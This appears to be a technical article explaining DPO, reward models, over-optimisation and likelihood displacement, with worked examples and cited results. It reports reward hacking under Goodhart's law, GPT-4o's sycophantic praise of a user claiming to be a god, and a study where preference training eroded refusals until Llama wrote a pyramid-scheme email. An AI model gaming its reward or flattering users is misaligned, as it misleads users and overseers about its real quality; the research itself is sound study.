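# Direct preference optimisation and its variants: do reward-model gains reflect real quality?

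## Background: preference training, reward models and over-optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure OpenAI had used to turn its GPT-3 model into an assistant that follows instructions. Their experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters.

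Suppose a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter chat model with DPO, and a reward model gives its answers a higher average score after training than before. A reward model is a separate network that gives any answer a single score meant to predict how people would judge it. The higher average may not mean that the chat model is better, because the score is only a learned estimate of people's preferences, and the training may have optimised for that same estimate. Whether the model has improved depends on where the score comes from and what the developer means by "better".

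### Supervised fine-tuning and preference pairs

A language model that has only been pretrained mainly continues text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. Given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model supplies George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, executive orders and plant breeders' rights. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by training the model to reproduce good answers to a set of prompts, using the same next-word objective as pretraining. For this step in training OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts, with answers written by a team of about 40 contractors (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

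Good answers take a lot of work to write, and for tone or tact there is often no single right answer to imitate. People find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example from a public dataset. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the user should check a recent source, and the user prefers the second answer. The label doesn't record the reason for the choice, which could have been the correct name, the polite caveat or the greater length.

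### Training a reward model

A reward model usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. The developer removes the last layer, which predicts the next word, and puts in its place a layer that outputs one number. Training then needs a rule that connects these numbers to the choices people made. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. For a prompt x and two answers with scores r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂), it gives the probability that a person prefers the first:

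$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If one answer scores 3 and the other 2, the lead is 1, and σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368) = 0.73. The model therefore predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. The prediction is 88% for a lead of 2 and 50% for equal scores.

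The training loss for a pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower, so pairs ranked in the wrong order change the scores most during training. Lambert notes that developers commonly make a single pass over the data because reward models overfit easily.

The resulting reward model predicts human choices only fairly well. In the InstructGPT project, reward models agreed 72% of the time with the labellers whose choices they were trained on, and 70% of the time with other labellers. The labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which suggests that much of the error comes from disagreement among people. But an accuracy figure does not show whether the errors are random or concentrated in one type of answer. If they are concentrated, a model trained against the reward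 model can learn to give that type of answer more often.

Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point by convention, and shifted their scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. *Poolwise* (2026) points out that adding a different constant for each prompt also leaves the loss, the accuracy on pairs and the ranking within each prompt unchanged. If a poem scores 4 and an answer about tax scores 2, that is therefore not evidence that the poem is better.

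The developer with the 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs to run both versions on the same prompts and compare their scores on each one, because the unknown constants cancel in the difference. The same average lead can still correspond to different preference rates. If the new model leads by 1 on every prompt, the formula predicts that people would prefer it 73% of the time. A lead of 10 on a tenth of the prompts and no lead on the rest also averages 1, but the predicted rate is then only 55%.

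### The classical objective

In RLHF the reward model becomes the target of training. The aim is a chat model π that scores highly without moving far from the reference model π_ref, the frozen copy from before preference training:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The left-hand term is the average score of the answers that the trained model writes. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution of answers has moved from the reference model's. It is the average, over answers written by the trained model, of the log of the ratio between each answer's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the trained model gives more answers that the reference model would seldom give. With natural logarithms, the unit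 is the nat. Beta is the penalty per nat, so a lower beta allows more change.

Reinforcement learning optimises this objective in repeated cycles. In each cycle, the model writes new answers to a batch of prompts, and each answer receives its reward-model score minus the penalty for divergence. An algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then makes the higher-scoring answers more probable and the lower-scoring ones less probable. DPO has the same objective but uses a loss computed directly on a fixed set of preference pairs.

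The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only on answers like those it learned from. Without it, Liu and colleagues explain, the chat model may drift away and exploit the reward model's weaknesses. The objective has an exact solution, which shows what beta does:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal trained model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's score. A lead of 0.1 in score multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by about 2.7 when beta is 0.1, and by about 22,000 when beta is 0.01.

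### Three things called reward

A DPO project can involve three different quantities called "reward", and a report that "reward went up" may refer to any of them.

Many developers have no human labels for their prompts, so they generate several answers with the chat model, score them with an existing reward model, and mark a high-scoring answer as chosen and a low-scoring one as rejected. This labelling happens before training starts. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, points out that the reward model takes no part in the fine-tuning itself. It influences the chat model through the labels, which also pass on its errors.

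The implicit reward is computed from the chat model itself. It is beta times the log of the ratio between the trained model's and the reference model's probability of an answer. If training has doubled the probability of an answer and beta is 0.1, the implicit reward is 0.1 × ln 2 ≈ 0.07. Training software commonly plots this quantity under the label "rewards". A widening gap between the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected answers means that the model is fitting its training pairs, as the loss is designed to make it do, and is not independent evidence of quality.

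The implicit reward predicts preferences rather poorly. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models generalise across diverse preferences, the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter DPO model from the Tülu 3 family averaged 55.4. Two recent reward models of the same size averaged 68.0 and 70.0, and an older one averaged 64.7. These models also differ in their training data, so the type of reward may not explain the whole gap. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) addresses this issue directly and traces a gap in generalisation to how the two types compute their scores.

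After training, the developer uses the scoring reward model to compare the new model's answers with the old one's, which gives the score in the opening question. Sometimes the same network does both the labelling and the scoring. A gain then shows that training succeeded in moving the model towards answers that this network scores highly. A scoring reward model from a different source gives better evidence of real quality, though two reward models trained on similar comparisons can share the same mistakes.

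### Over-optimisation and Goodhart's law

Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy score keeps rising, or the model keeps fitting its preference data better, while real quality falls. It differs from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, so testing on held-out examples reveals the problem. An over-optimised model may score just as well on new prompts as on old ones because, according to Lambert, it has truly improved at the proxy, but the proxy itself is flawed. Scoring more test prompts with the same reward model will therefore not reveal the problem.

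Reward-model over-optimisation is an example of Goodhart's law, commonly stated as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target". Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe how this happens in language models in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Early in training, high scores correlate with real quality. Strong optimisation then moves the model towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data, where surface features such as length or an authoritative tone can dominate the score.

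*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) illustrates the mechanism with a small numerical example. A reference model gives one of three answers to a prompt, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptabilities, meaning the probabilities that the user would find them acceptable, are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy reward gives 60% weight to acceptability and 40% to a spurious feature on which the third answer scores very high. The resulting rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the highest reward goes to the third answer, which is both the rarest and the least acceptable.

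On the reference model's own answers this proxy looks excellent. Its correlation with acceptability works out at 0.88. Draw two different answers at random, and it ranks them correctly 92% of the time, because nearly every such pair consists of the two common answers. Now apply the exact solution of the classical objective at lower and lower values of beta:

| Beta | KL divergence (nats) | Share of the worst answer | Mean proxy reward | Mean acceptability |
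|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.82 |
| 0.04 | 0.55 | 6% | 0.617 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.55 |
| Towards 0 | 3.91 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

At first, the optimisation mostly shifts probability from the mediocre second answer to the good first one, so reward and acceptability rise together. Once the second answer has almost no probability left, the only way to gain more reward is to shift probability from the first answer to the third, whose reward is 0.02 higher. As beta falls from 0.04 to 0.005, the mean reward rises by less than 0.02 while acceptability drops from 0.86 to 0.55. Because the reward never falls, tracking it alone would not reveal the drop in acceptability.

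*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines "reward hacking" more narrowly. The proxy must correlate with true reward under the starting model, and the optimised model must have a lower true reward than the starting model. In the example, this happens only when beta is below about 0.008. Between that value and the one near 0.04 where true reward peaks, the model is over-optimised but still better than it was before training. Comparing it only with the starting model would therefore show an improvement and miss the drop from the peak.

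This toy example proves that a reward model can pass an accuracy test on ordinary answers and still be a bad target for optimisation. Its beta values suit a reward that runs from 0 to 1 and are no guide to settings for a real run. A DPO model trained on finite data also will not exactly match the ideal solution.

### What "quality" can mean

Gans's examples specify a true acceptability for each answer. Outside such examples, "quality" can mean at least three things: what raters prefer, what is correct, and what serves the person who asked. Preference is almost the only measure available for a short poem about a goldfish, Lambert's example, but raters can prefer a wrong answer when the question is factual.

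The InstructGPT results are an early example of how a gain in human preference does not guarantee a gain in truthfulness. Labellers preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the small model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of its own size. The larger InstructGPT models improved on both measures, so preference and truthfulness often improve together.

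The preferences raters express can also differ from those they would hold on reflection. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses people who compare answers without full attention and fall back on a default, such as a liking for a familiar format. If the default is consistent, Bradley-Terry scores represent it well, so the reward model ranks some pairs in the opposite order from careful judgement, and the model's fit would not reveal this.

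The raters are usually not the users, either. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a labeller who reads only the prompt may misjudge what its author wanted. They also asked their labellers to put helpfulness first in the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Even the user's own immediate approval can be a poor guide to the user's interests. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o so flattering that when a user claimed to be both a god and a prophet, the model called the claim powerful and encouraged it. According to Lambert, preference data can reinforce this behaviour when it gives too much weight to being supportive and too little to being accurate. A reward model trained on such data would score the flattering answer as an improvement.

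## What direct preference optimisation does to a model

For one preference pair, a developer can compute the DPO loss from four numbers: the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers under the model in training and under the reference model. The loss depends on how much the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities has changed from the reference model, not on how high or low either one ends up. This makes one of DPO's best-studied failures possible.

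### From the objective to the loss

The derivation starts from the classical objective. For one prompt x, that objective is an average over the answers y that the model π writes:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Dividing by −β turns this into minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Now take the exact solution given earlier, this time with its normalising term:

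$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The normalising term Z(x) makes the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. The quantity to minimise can be written as KL(π‖π\*) − log Z(x). Since log Z(x) does not depend on π, only the KL term matters for choosing π. That term is never negative and equals zero only when π and π\* are the same, so the best model is π\*.

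Nobody can compute π\* directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the words and word fragments from which a model builds text, there are 10^1500 possible answers of 300 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues got round the sum by solving the same equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

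The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels. What remains expresses people's preferences entirely through the probabilities of two language models. The last step puts the model in training, π_θ, in the place of the unknown π\* and adjusts its weights to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible. For a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is:

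$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} \right)$$

DPO trains on the same logistic loss as a reward model, but uses an implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. This substitution does not restrict which preferences the model can express. Rafailov and colleagues proved that subtracting a constant for each prompt converts any reward function to the implicit form without changing any preferences. The proof assumes that the reference model gives every possible answer a nonzero probability.

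DPO is equivalent to RLHF at the ideal end point of training. This equivalence assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the pairs cover the space of possible answers, but a dataset of 60,000 pairs covers almost none of that space.

### How one pair changes the model

The gradient of the loss shows what a single training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\; \sigma\big(\hat r(y^-) - \hat r(y^+)\big)\, \Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\Big]$$

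Here r̂ is the implicit reward. The bracketed term pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, with equal weight. The factor in front is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong ordering, so pairs the model ranks wrongly have more influence.

If training with beta at 0.1 has raised the log-probability of a pair's chosen answer by 2 nats and lowered that of the rejected answer by 3, the chosen answer is 7.4 times as probable as before and the rejected answer a twentieth as probable. Multiplying the log-probability changes by beta gives implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.3, a margin of 0.5. The predicted preference for the chosen answer is σ(0.5) = 62%, the loss is −ln 0.62 = 0.47, and the pair's weight in the next step is 0.38. If the chosen answer's log-probability had instead fallen by 3 nats and the rejected answer's had risen by 2,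 the margin would be −0.5, the loss 0.97 and the weight 0.62.

Before training, all log-ratios are zero, so every pair has a loss of 0.69 and a weight of 0.5. This holds even for pairs whose rejected answer is far more probable than the chosen one, because implicit rewards measure change from the reference model. If the reference model gave the rejected answer a log-probability 10 nats higher than the chosen one, the changes in the example would reduce that gap to 5 nats. The pair would then count as correctly ranked under DPO, although the model would still be about 150 times more likely to write the rejected answer.

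The weighting matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising the probability of chosen answers and lowering that of rejected ones without the weight. On summarisation, the resulting model produced long strings of the word "when", which they attributed to lowering probabilities without limit.

Beta sets how far the log-probabilities must move before a pair loses its influence. A predicted preference of 90% requires a margin of 2.2, so the two log-ratios must differ by 4.4 nats when beta is 0.5 and by 22 nats when beta is 0.1. But beta limits change only through the answers in the dataset. The classical objective measures divergence on answers the model currently writes. DPO generates no answers during training and has no separate penalty for changes to answers outside the dataset.

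### The original experiments

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks. In the first, GPT-2-large, with about 0.8 billion parameters, had to turn the opening words of film reviews into positive reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the gold reward, which was used both to label the training pairs and to score the results. Over 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO reached the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It beat PPO even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. This is good evidence that DPO optimises its target efficiently. However, the experiment could not reveal over-optimisation, because the classifier that labelled the pairs also defined quality.

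The second task was to summarise Reddit posts, using GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and comparisons made by people. At temperature 0, where the model always writes its most probable next token, the AI judge, GPT-4, rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's about 57% of the time. At higher temperatures, PPO's results could drop to those of the base model, while DPO's held up better. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's did so 26% of the time.

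For the third task, single-turn dialogue, the researchers used Pythia-2.8B and a public dataset of 170,000 conversations from Anthropic. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers beat the dataset's chosen answers, and it did about as well as best-of-128. The public PPO model the researchers tried did no better than the untuned base model, so they used best-of-128 as a rough substitute for PPO.

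Because two of the three results relied on GPT-4's judgements, Rafailov and colleagues compared those judgements with people's. Twenty-five volunteers, mostly Stanford students in technical subjects, each compared 25 pairs of summaries. They preferred DPO's summaries (at temperature 0.25) to PPO's (at temperature 0) in 58% of 272 judgements. Two volunteers who saw the same pair agreed 65% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with a volunteer 67% or 70% of the time, depending on its prompt.

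But the winner also depended on the prompt given to GPT-4. When asked which summary better covered the important points, GPT-4 preferred DPO only 47% of the time. A prompt that also asked for concision raised this to 54%, closer to the human figure, and the researchers used that prompt for their main results. The human figure is uncertain too, because the 272 judgements covered only about 150 different comparisons, which leaves a margin of error of roughly 6 to 8 percentage points. The volunteers rated no dialogue, so they could not catch GPT-4's errors there. In one published example, the DPO model correctly answered that 7 plus 2 is nine and then rambled, and GPT-4 preferred the dataset's incorrect answer of 11.

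These experiments provide too little evidence about how DPO would affect an 8-billion-parameter chat model. None used a model with more than 6 billion parameters or one that had already had preference training. Each task used a single model size, so the results cannot show how DPO's behaviour changes with scale. The outputs were short, and the researchers did not measure factual accuracy.

Later work has made the comparison with PPO less favourable to DPO. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) trained Baichuan2-33B, a Chinese and English model with 33 billion parameters, to write Chinese poems and slogans with strict formal rules. PPO beat DPO on six of seven scores, including correct tone patterns in poems (0.82 against 0.75). The scores came from fixed rules, so they do not depend on a judge's taste, but the test sets were the company's own.

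### One loss, many models

A pair with log-ratios of −4 and −9 has implicit rewards of −0.4 and −0.9. The margin is 0.5, the same as for the earlier pair with log-ratios of +2 and −3, so the predicted preference is again 62% and the loss is 0.47. But the chosen answer here is 55 times less probable than before training, and the rejected answer is about 8,100 times less probable. The probabilities of all answers must add up to 1, so other answers have gained the probability these two lost. The loss doesn't measure the quality of those other answers, because they aren't in the pair.

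In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers over a training run in which the loss also falls. They call it benign if the answers that become more likely are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

The loss permits displacement because it leaves most of the model undetermined. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a prompt that has only three possible answers. The dataset contains two comparisons, and the first answer is labelled better than the second in one and worse in the other. If the reference model gives these two answers equal probability, the loss is lowest when the trained model does too. Probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) satisfy this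 condition, as do probabilities arbitrarily close to (0, 0, 1) if the first two are equal. The total loss is 1.39 in both cases, but the second model almost always gives the third answer, which does not appear in either comparison.

The contradictory labels give the loss a definite minimum, so the example can be worked out exactly. Even without the contradiction, the loss doesn't determine the third answer's probability. If the only label prefers the first answer to the second, the loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. A model that gives the three answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01 therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 0.01, 0.001 and 0.989.

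An explicit reward model trained on the same labels would also give the third answer an arbitrary score. In RLHF, however, that score would affect training only if the chat model generated the answer, and the KL penalty would grow as the model generated it more often. In DPO, the third answer can gain probability without any change in the loss.

To test whether training moves in this direction, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned a small recurrent network on one short sequence, then trained it on a single preference for that sequence over another. DPO made both sequences less probable and moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair. Two related losses, IPO and SLiC, did the same.

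### Where the probability goes

Which answers gain probability during DPO depends on how the network represents them. In the simplest tests by Razin and colleagues, the model had to say in one word whether it agreed with a statement. The researchers briefly fine-tuned three models on the chosen word, then trained them with DPO on a single pair of answers per run. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless.

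The reversals of meaning were mostly brief. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" was among the three tokens that gained the most probability after five training steps in all eight runs that the researchers kept. By step 25, variants of "no" had replaced it. Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", shifted towards "No" or "Never" only at the start of isolated runs. These tests show that displacement can occur with short answers and a small dataset, but they are weaker evidence of what a model prefers after a full training run.

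Razin and colleagues explain the reversals through geometry. A language model picks its next token by comparing an internal vector, the hidden embedding, with a stored vector for each token. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding along the difference between those two words' vectors. The subtraction removes much of what the words have in common. In Gemma-2B, the part of the difference that pointed along the vector for "No" had a length of 0.16, and the part at right angles to it had a length of 3.14. The step therefore hardly favoured "No", and it raised the score of any other word whose vector lay in the direction of the larger part.

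For longer answers, the analysis leads to a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over all positions in the chosen and the rejected answer, then:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

A high CHES score means that the model represents the two answers similarly. The theory treats hidden embeddings as freely adjustable, which they are not in real networks, so Razin and colleagues tested its prediction. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, by CHES score and trained on groups of 512 taken from five points in the ranking. In every model tested, the chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores. In the lowest-scoring groups, they gained probability. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier work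 had proposed as the cause, did not predict displacement.

*3D-Properties* offers a different account, in which the rejected answer's probability falls first and pulls the chosen answer's down with it. Yan and colleagues calculate that if the chosen answer is N times as probable as the rejected one, the loss is N times as sensitive to the rejected answer's probability as to the chosen answer's. This asymmetry is partly a matter of units, since the loss pushes the two log-probabilities equally hard. The explanation also requires that suppressing one answer partly suppresses the other, because answers to the same prompt share words and phrasing, and the two accounts agree on this point.

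### When displacement does harm

The most serious result in *Unintentional Unalignment* concerns safety. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or non-refusal, and refusals counted as better. When both answers were the same type, a reward model chose the better one.

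Training on these pairs made the models less safe. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers had been refusals, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal to another. In one published example, the prompt was a request for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama's two original answers were short refusals with almost the same wording, but after training it wrote the email.

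The size of the drop partly reflects the settings. The researchers considered five learning rates and chose the largest at which the loss still ended lower than it began. That rate was five times the default in the original DPO experiments, and a lower one might do less damage. The pattern is still plausible in ordinary projects, because a developer who improves an already decent model with its own answers will produce many pairs of nearly equal answers.

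In general chat training, displacement is often harmless, and some of it is unavoidable. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues point out that the reference model has usually been fine-tuned on the chosen answers, so they resemble its own output. Averaged over the reference model's own output, the log-ratio equals minus the KL divergence of the reference model from the trained one. This average cannot be positive, and it falls as the trained model moves away from the reference. In their experiments, win rates first rose and then dropped as the average fell, so falling probabilities are an ambiguous warning sign during training.

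Two runs by Yan and colleagues on mathematics problems show that the probability of the chosen answers can be a misleading sign of whether a model has improved. In one, Baichuan2-13B trained on pairs written by the 33-billion-parameter model in the same family. The average log-probability per token of the chosen answers fell by 0.05, which adds up to 15 nats over 300 tokens, but the share of problems solved with full marks rose from 6.0% to 7.9%. In the other run, the chosen answers were textbook solutions and the rejected ones came from an early Qwen model. The chosen answers became more probable, but the share solved fell to 3.2%. The 33-billion-parameter model improved with both kinds of pair, so pairs like those in the second run are not always harmful.

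Token-level measurements help to explain how a model can improve while its chosen answers become less probable. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and computed the log-ratio of every token. Most log-ratios lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in an answer was typically around −10, which makes that token about 22,000 times less probable. A few such tokens can account for much of the drop in an answer's probability while most of the model's word choices hardly change.

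### Attempts to prevent it

Some remedies add a term to the loss to keep the chosen answer's probability from falling. The best known is DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024 with their Smaug models. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the extra term as keeping log-likelihoods high when the two answers differ by only a few edits. The term subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen answer becomes less probable than under the reference model. With a penalty of 0.1 per nat, the margin for the pair with log-ratios of −4 and −9 would fall from 0.5 to 0.1, and its loss would rise from 0.47 to 0.64. The pair with +2 and −3 would be unaffected.

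A simpler option is to add the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss on the chosen answer. Yan and colleagues show that this term keeps raising the chosen answer's probability after the rejected answer's probability has fallen close to zero, when DPO's own effect on the chosen answer has weakened. They also tried a smaller beta for the rejected answer than for the chosen one, to slow the fall in the rejected answer's probability. This raised the 33-billion-parameter model's scores on two mathematics tests from 29.9% to 30.1% and from 80.2% to 81.2%, gains too small to distinguish from chance with 1,000 to 2,000 questions.

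Im and colleagues instead penalise changes in the combined probability of the two answers, after adjusting for length. The chosen answer can then gain only roughly as much probability as the rejected one loses. They compared this method, N-DPO, with the older remedies on three chat models trained on UltraFeedback. In the table, the first number in each cell is the win rate against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses an AI judge and corrects for length. The second is the change, in points, in the average score on seven tests of knowledge and common sense.

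| Training | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 18.8% / 0 | 18.2% / 0 | 4.5% / 0 |
| DPO | 21.7% / −3.3 | 23.7% / −2.8 | 9.0% / −1.6 |
| DPO with SFT term | 4.1% / +0.5 | 20.1% / +3.9 | 2.7% / −4.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 15.9% / +1.4 | 18.2% / +0.8 | 4.4% / +1.3 |
| N-DPO | 25.0% / +3.0 | 25.5% / −1.0 | 9.9% / +0.7 |

DPO-Positive protected the models' general abilities but removed nearly all of DPO's gain in win rate. The SFT term made two of the three models worse than they were before training. One likely reason is that it trains the model to imitate the chosen answers, which in UltraFeedback came from other models and may be worse than what Llama-3.1 already writes. N-DPO had the highest win rate in all three cases. Its inventors ran the comparison and tuned every method on an earlier version of the same benchmark, so an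 independent test could well find a smaller advantage.

The alternative is to change the pairs. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Refusal rates then rose instead of falling, and by more than with an SFT term. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked equally well, but refusal rates dropped again beyond that. Some displacement remained with the filter, and Llama's chosen answers still lost 28 nats on average, whereas they gained 29 with the SFT term. The filter removed mostly pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals, and the remaining pairs showed the model the difference between refusing and complying.

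Discarding that much data is wasteful. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) keep the difficult pairs with a method called MixDPO, which applies the DPO loss to pairs whose quality ratings clearly differ. For the 7,387 UltraFeedback pairs with a rating gap below 0.5, it uses only the chosen answer, as an example to imitate. Models based on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B did better on three AI-judged benchmarks when trained with MixDPO than with plain DPO. However, a small rating gap is only a rough guide to displacement, because two equally good answers can have few words in common.

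Researchers are still looking for a general solution to displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in DPO's derivation with other measures of distance, to find ones that keep the loss computable without driving both answers' probabilities towards zero. In September 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still described displacement as a critical issue for DPO and its relatives. It proposes treating ambiguous pairs as local hints about which direction improves the model, instead of applying a DPO-style loss to them.

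## Choosing among the successors: IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO

Most remedies for displacement add a term to DPO's loss or change the preference pairs. Four better-known methods, IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO, replace the loss. Researchers published them in 2023 and 2024, each with experiments in which the new method beat DPO. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, sort preference-training methods by how they connect scores to preferences, how they keep the model near its starting point, and whether they train on fixed or freshly generated answers. The four successors differ from DPO in the first or second of these, but in their standard form they all learn from a fixed dataset, as DPO does.

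The developer with an 8-billion-parameter chat model needs to know whether a new loss would improve the model more than tuning the old one better.

### IPO: a fixed target for the gap

Most preference datasets contain each pair only once, so the chosen answer appears to be preferred 100% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 100% preference requires an infinite score difference between the two answers. DPO's loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios grows, whatever the value of beta, so the regularisation towards the reference model weakens.

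Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that DPO still assumes that a score for each answer can stand in for preferences between answers. Their general objective maximises some function of the probability that people prefer the model's answer to a rival one, minus a KL penalty with weight τ. DPO corresponds to using the log-odds of that probability. Raising a preference from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, as much as raising it from 50% to 91%, so near-certain preferences can outweigh any penalty. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses the probability itself, for which the same step adds only 0.009. The resulting loss is:

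$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left( \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau} \right)^2$$

The loss is zero when the gap equals 1/(2τ), and it rises again if the gap grows further. With τ at 0.1, the target is 5 nats. If the dataset contains conflicting labels for a pair, the best gap depends on how they divide:

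| Share of labels for the chosen answer | Best gap under DPO (beta = 0.1) | Best gap under IPO (τ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2.0 nats | 0.5 nats |
| 99% | 46 nats | 4.9 nats |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 nats |

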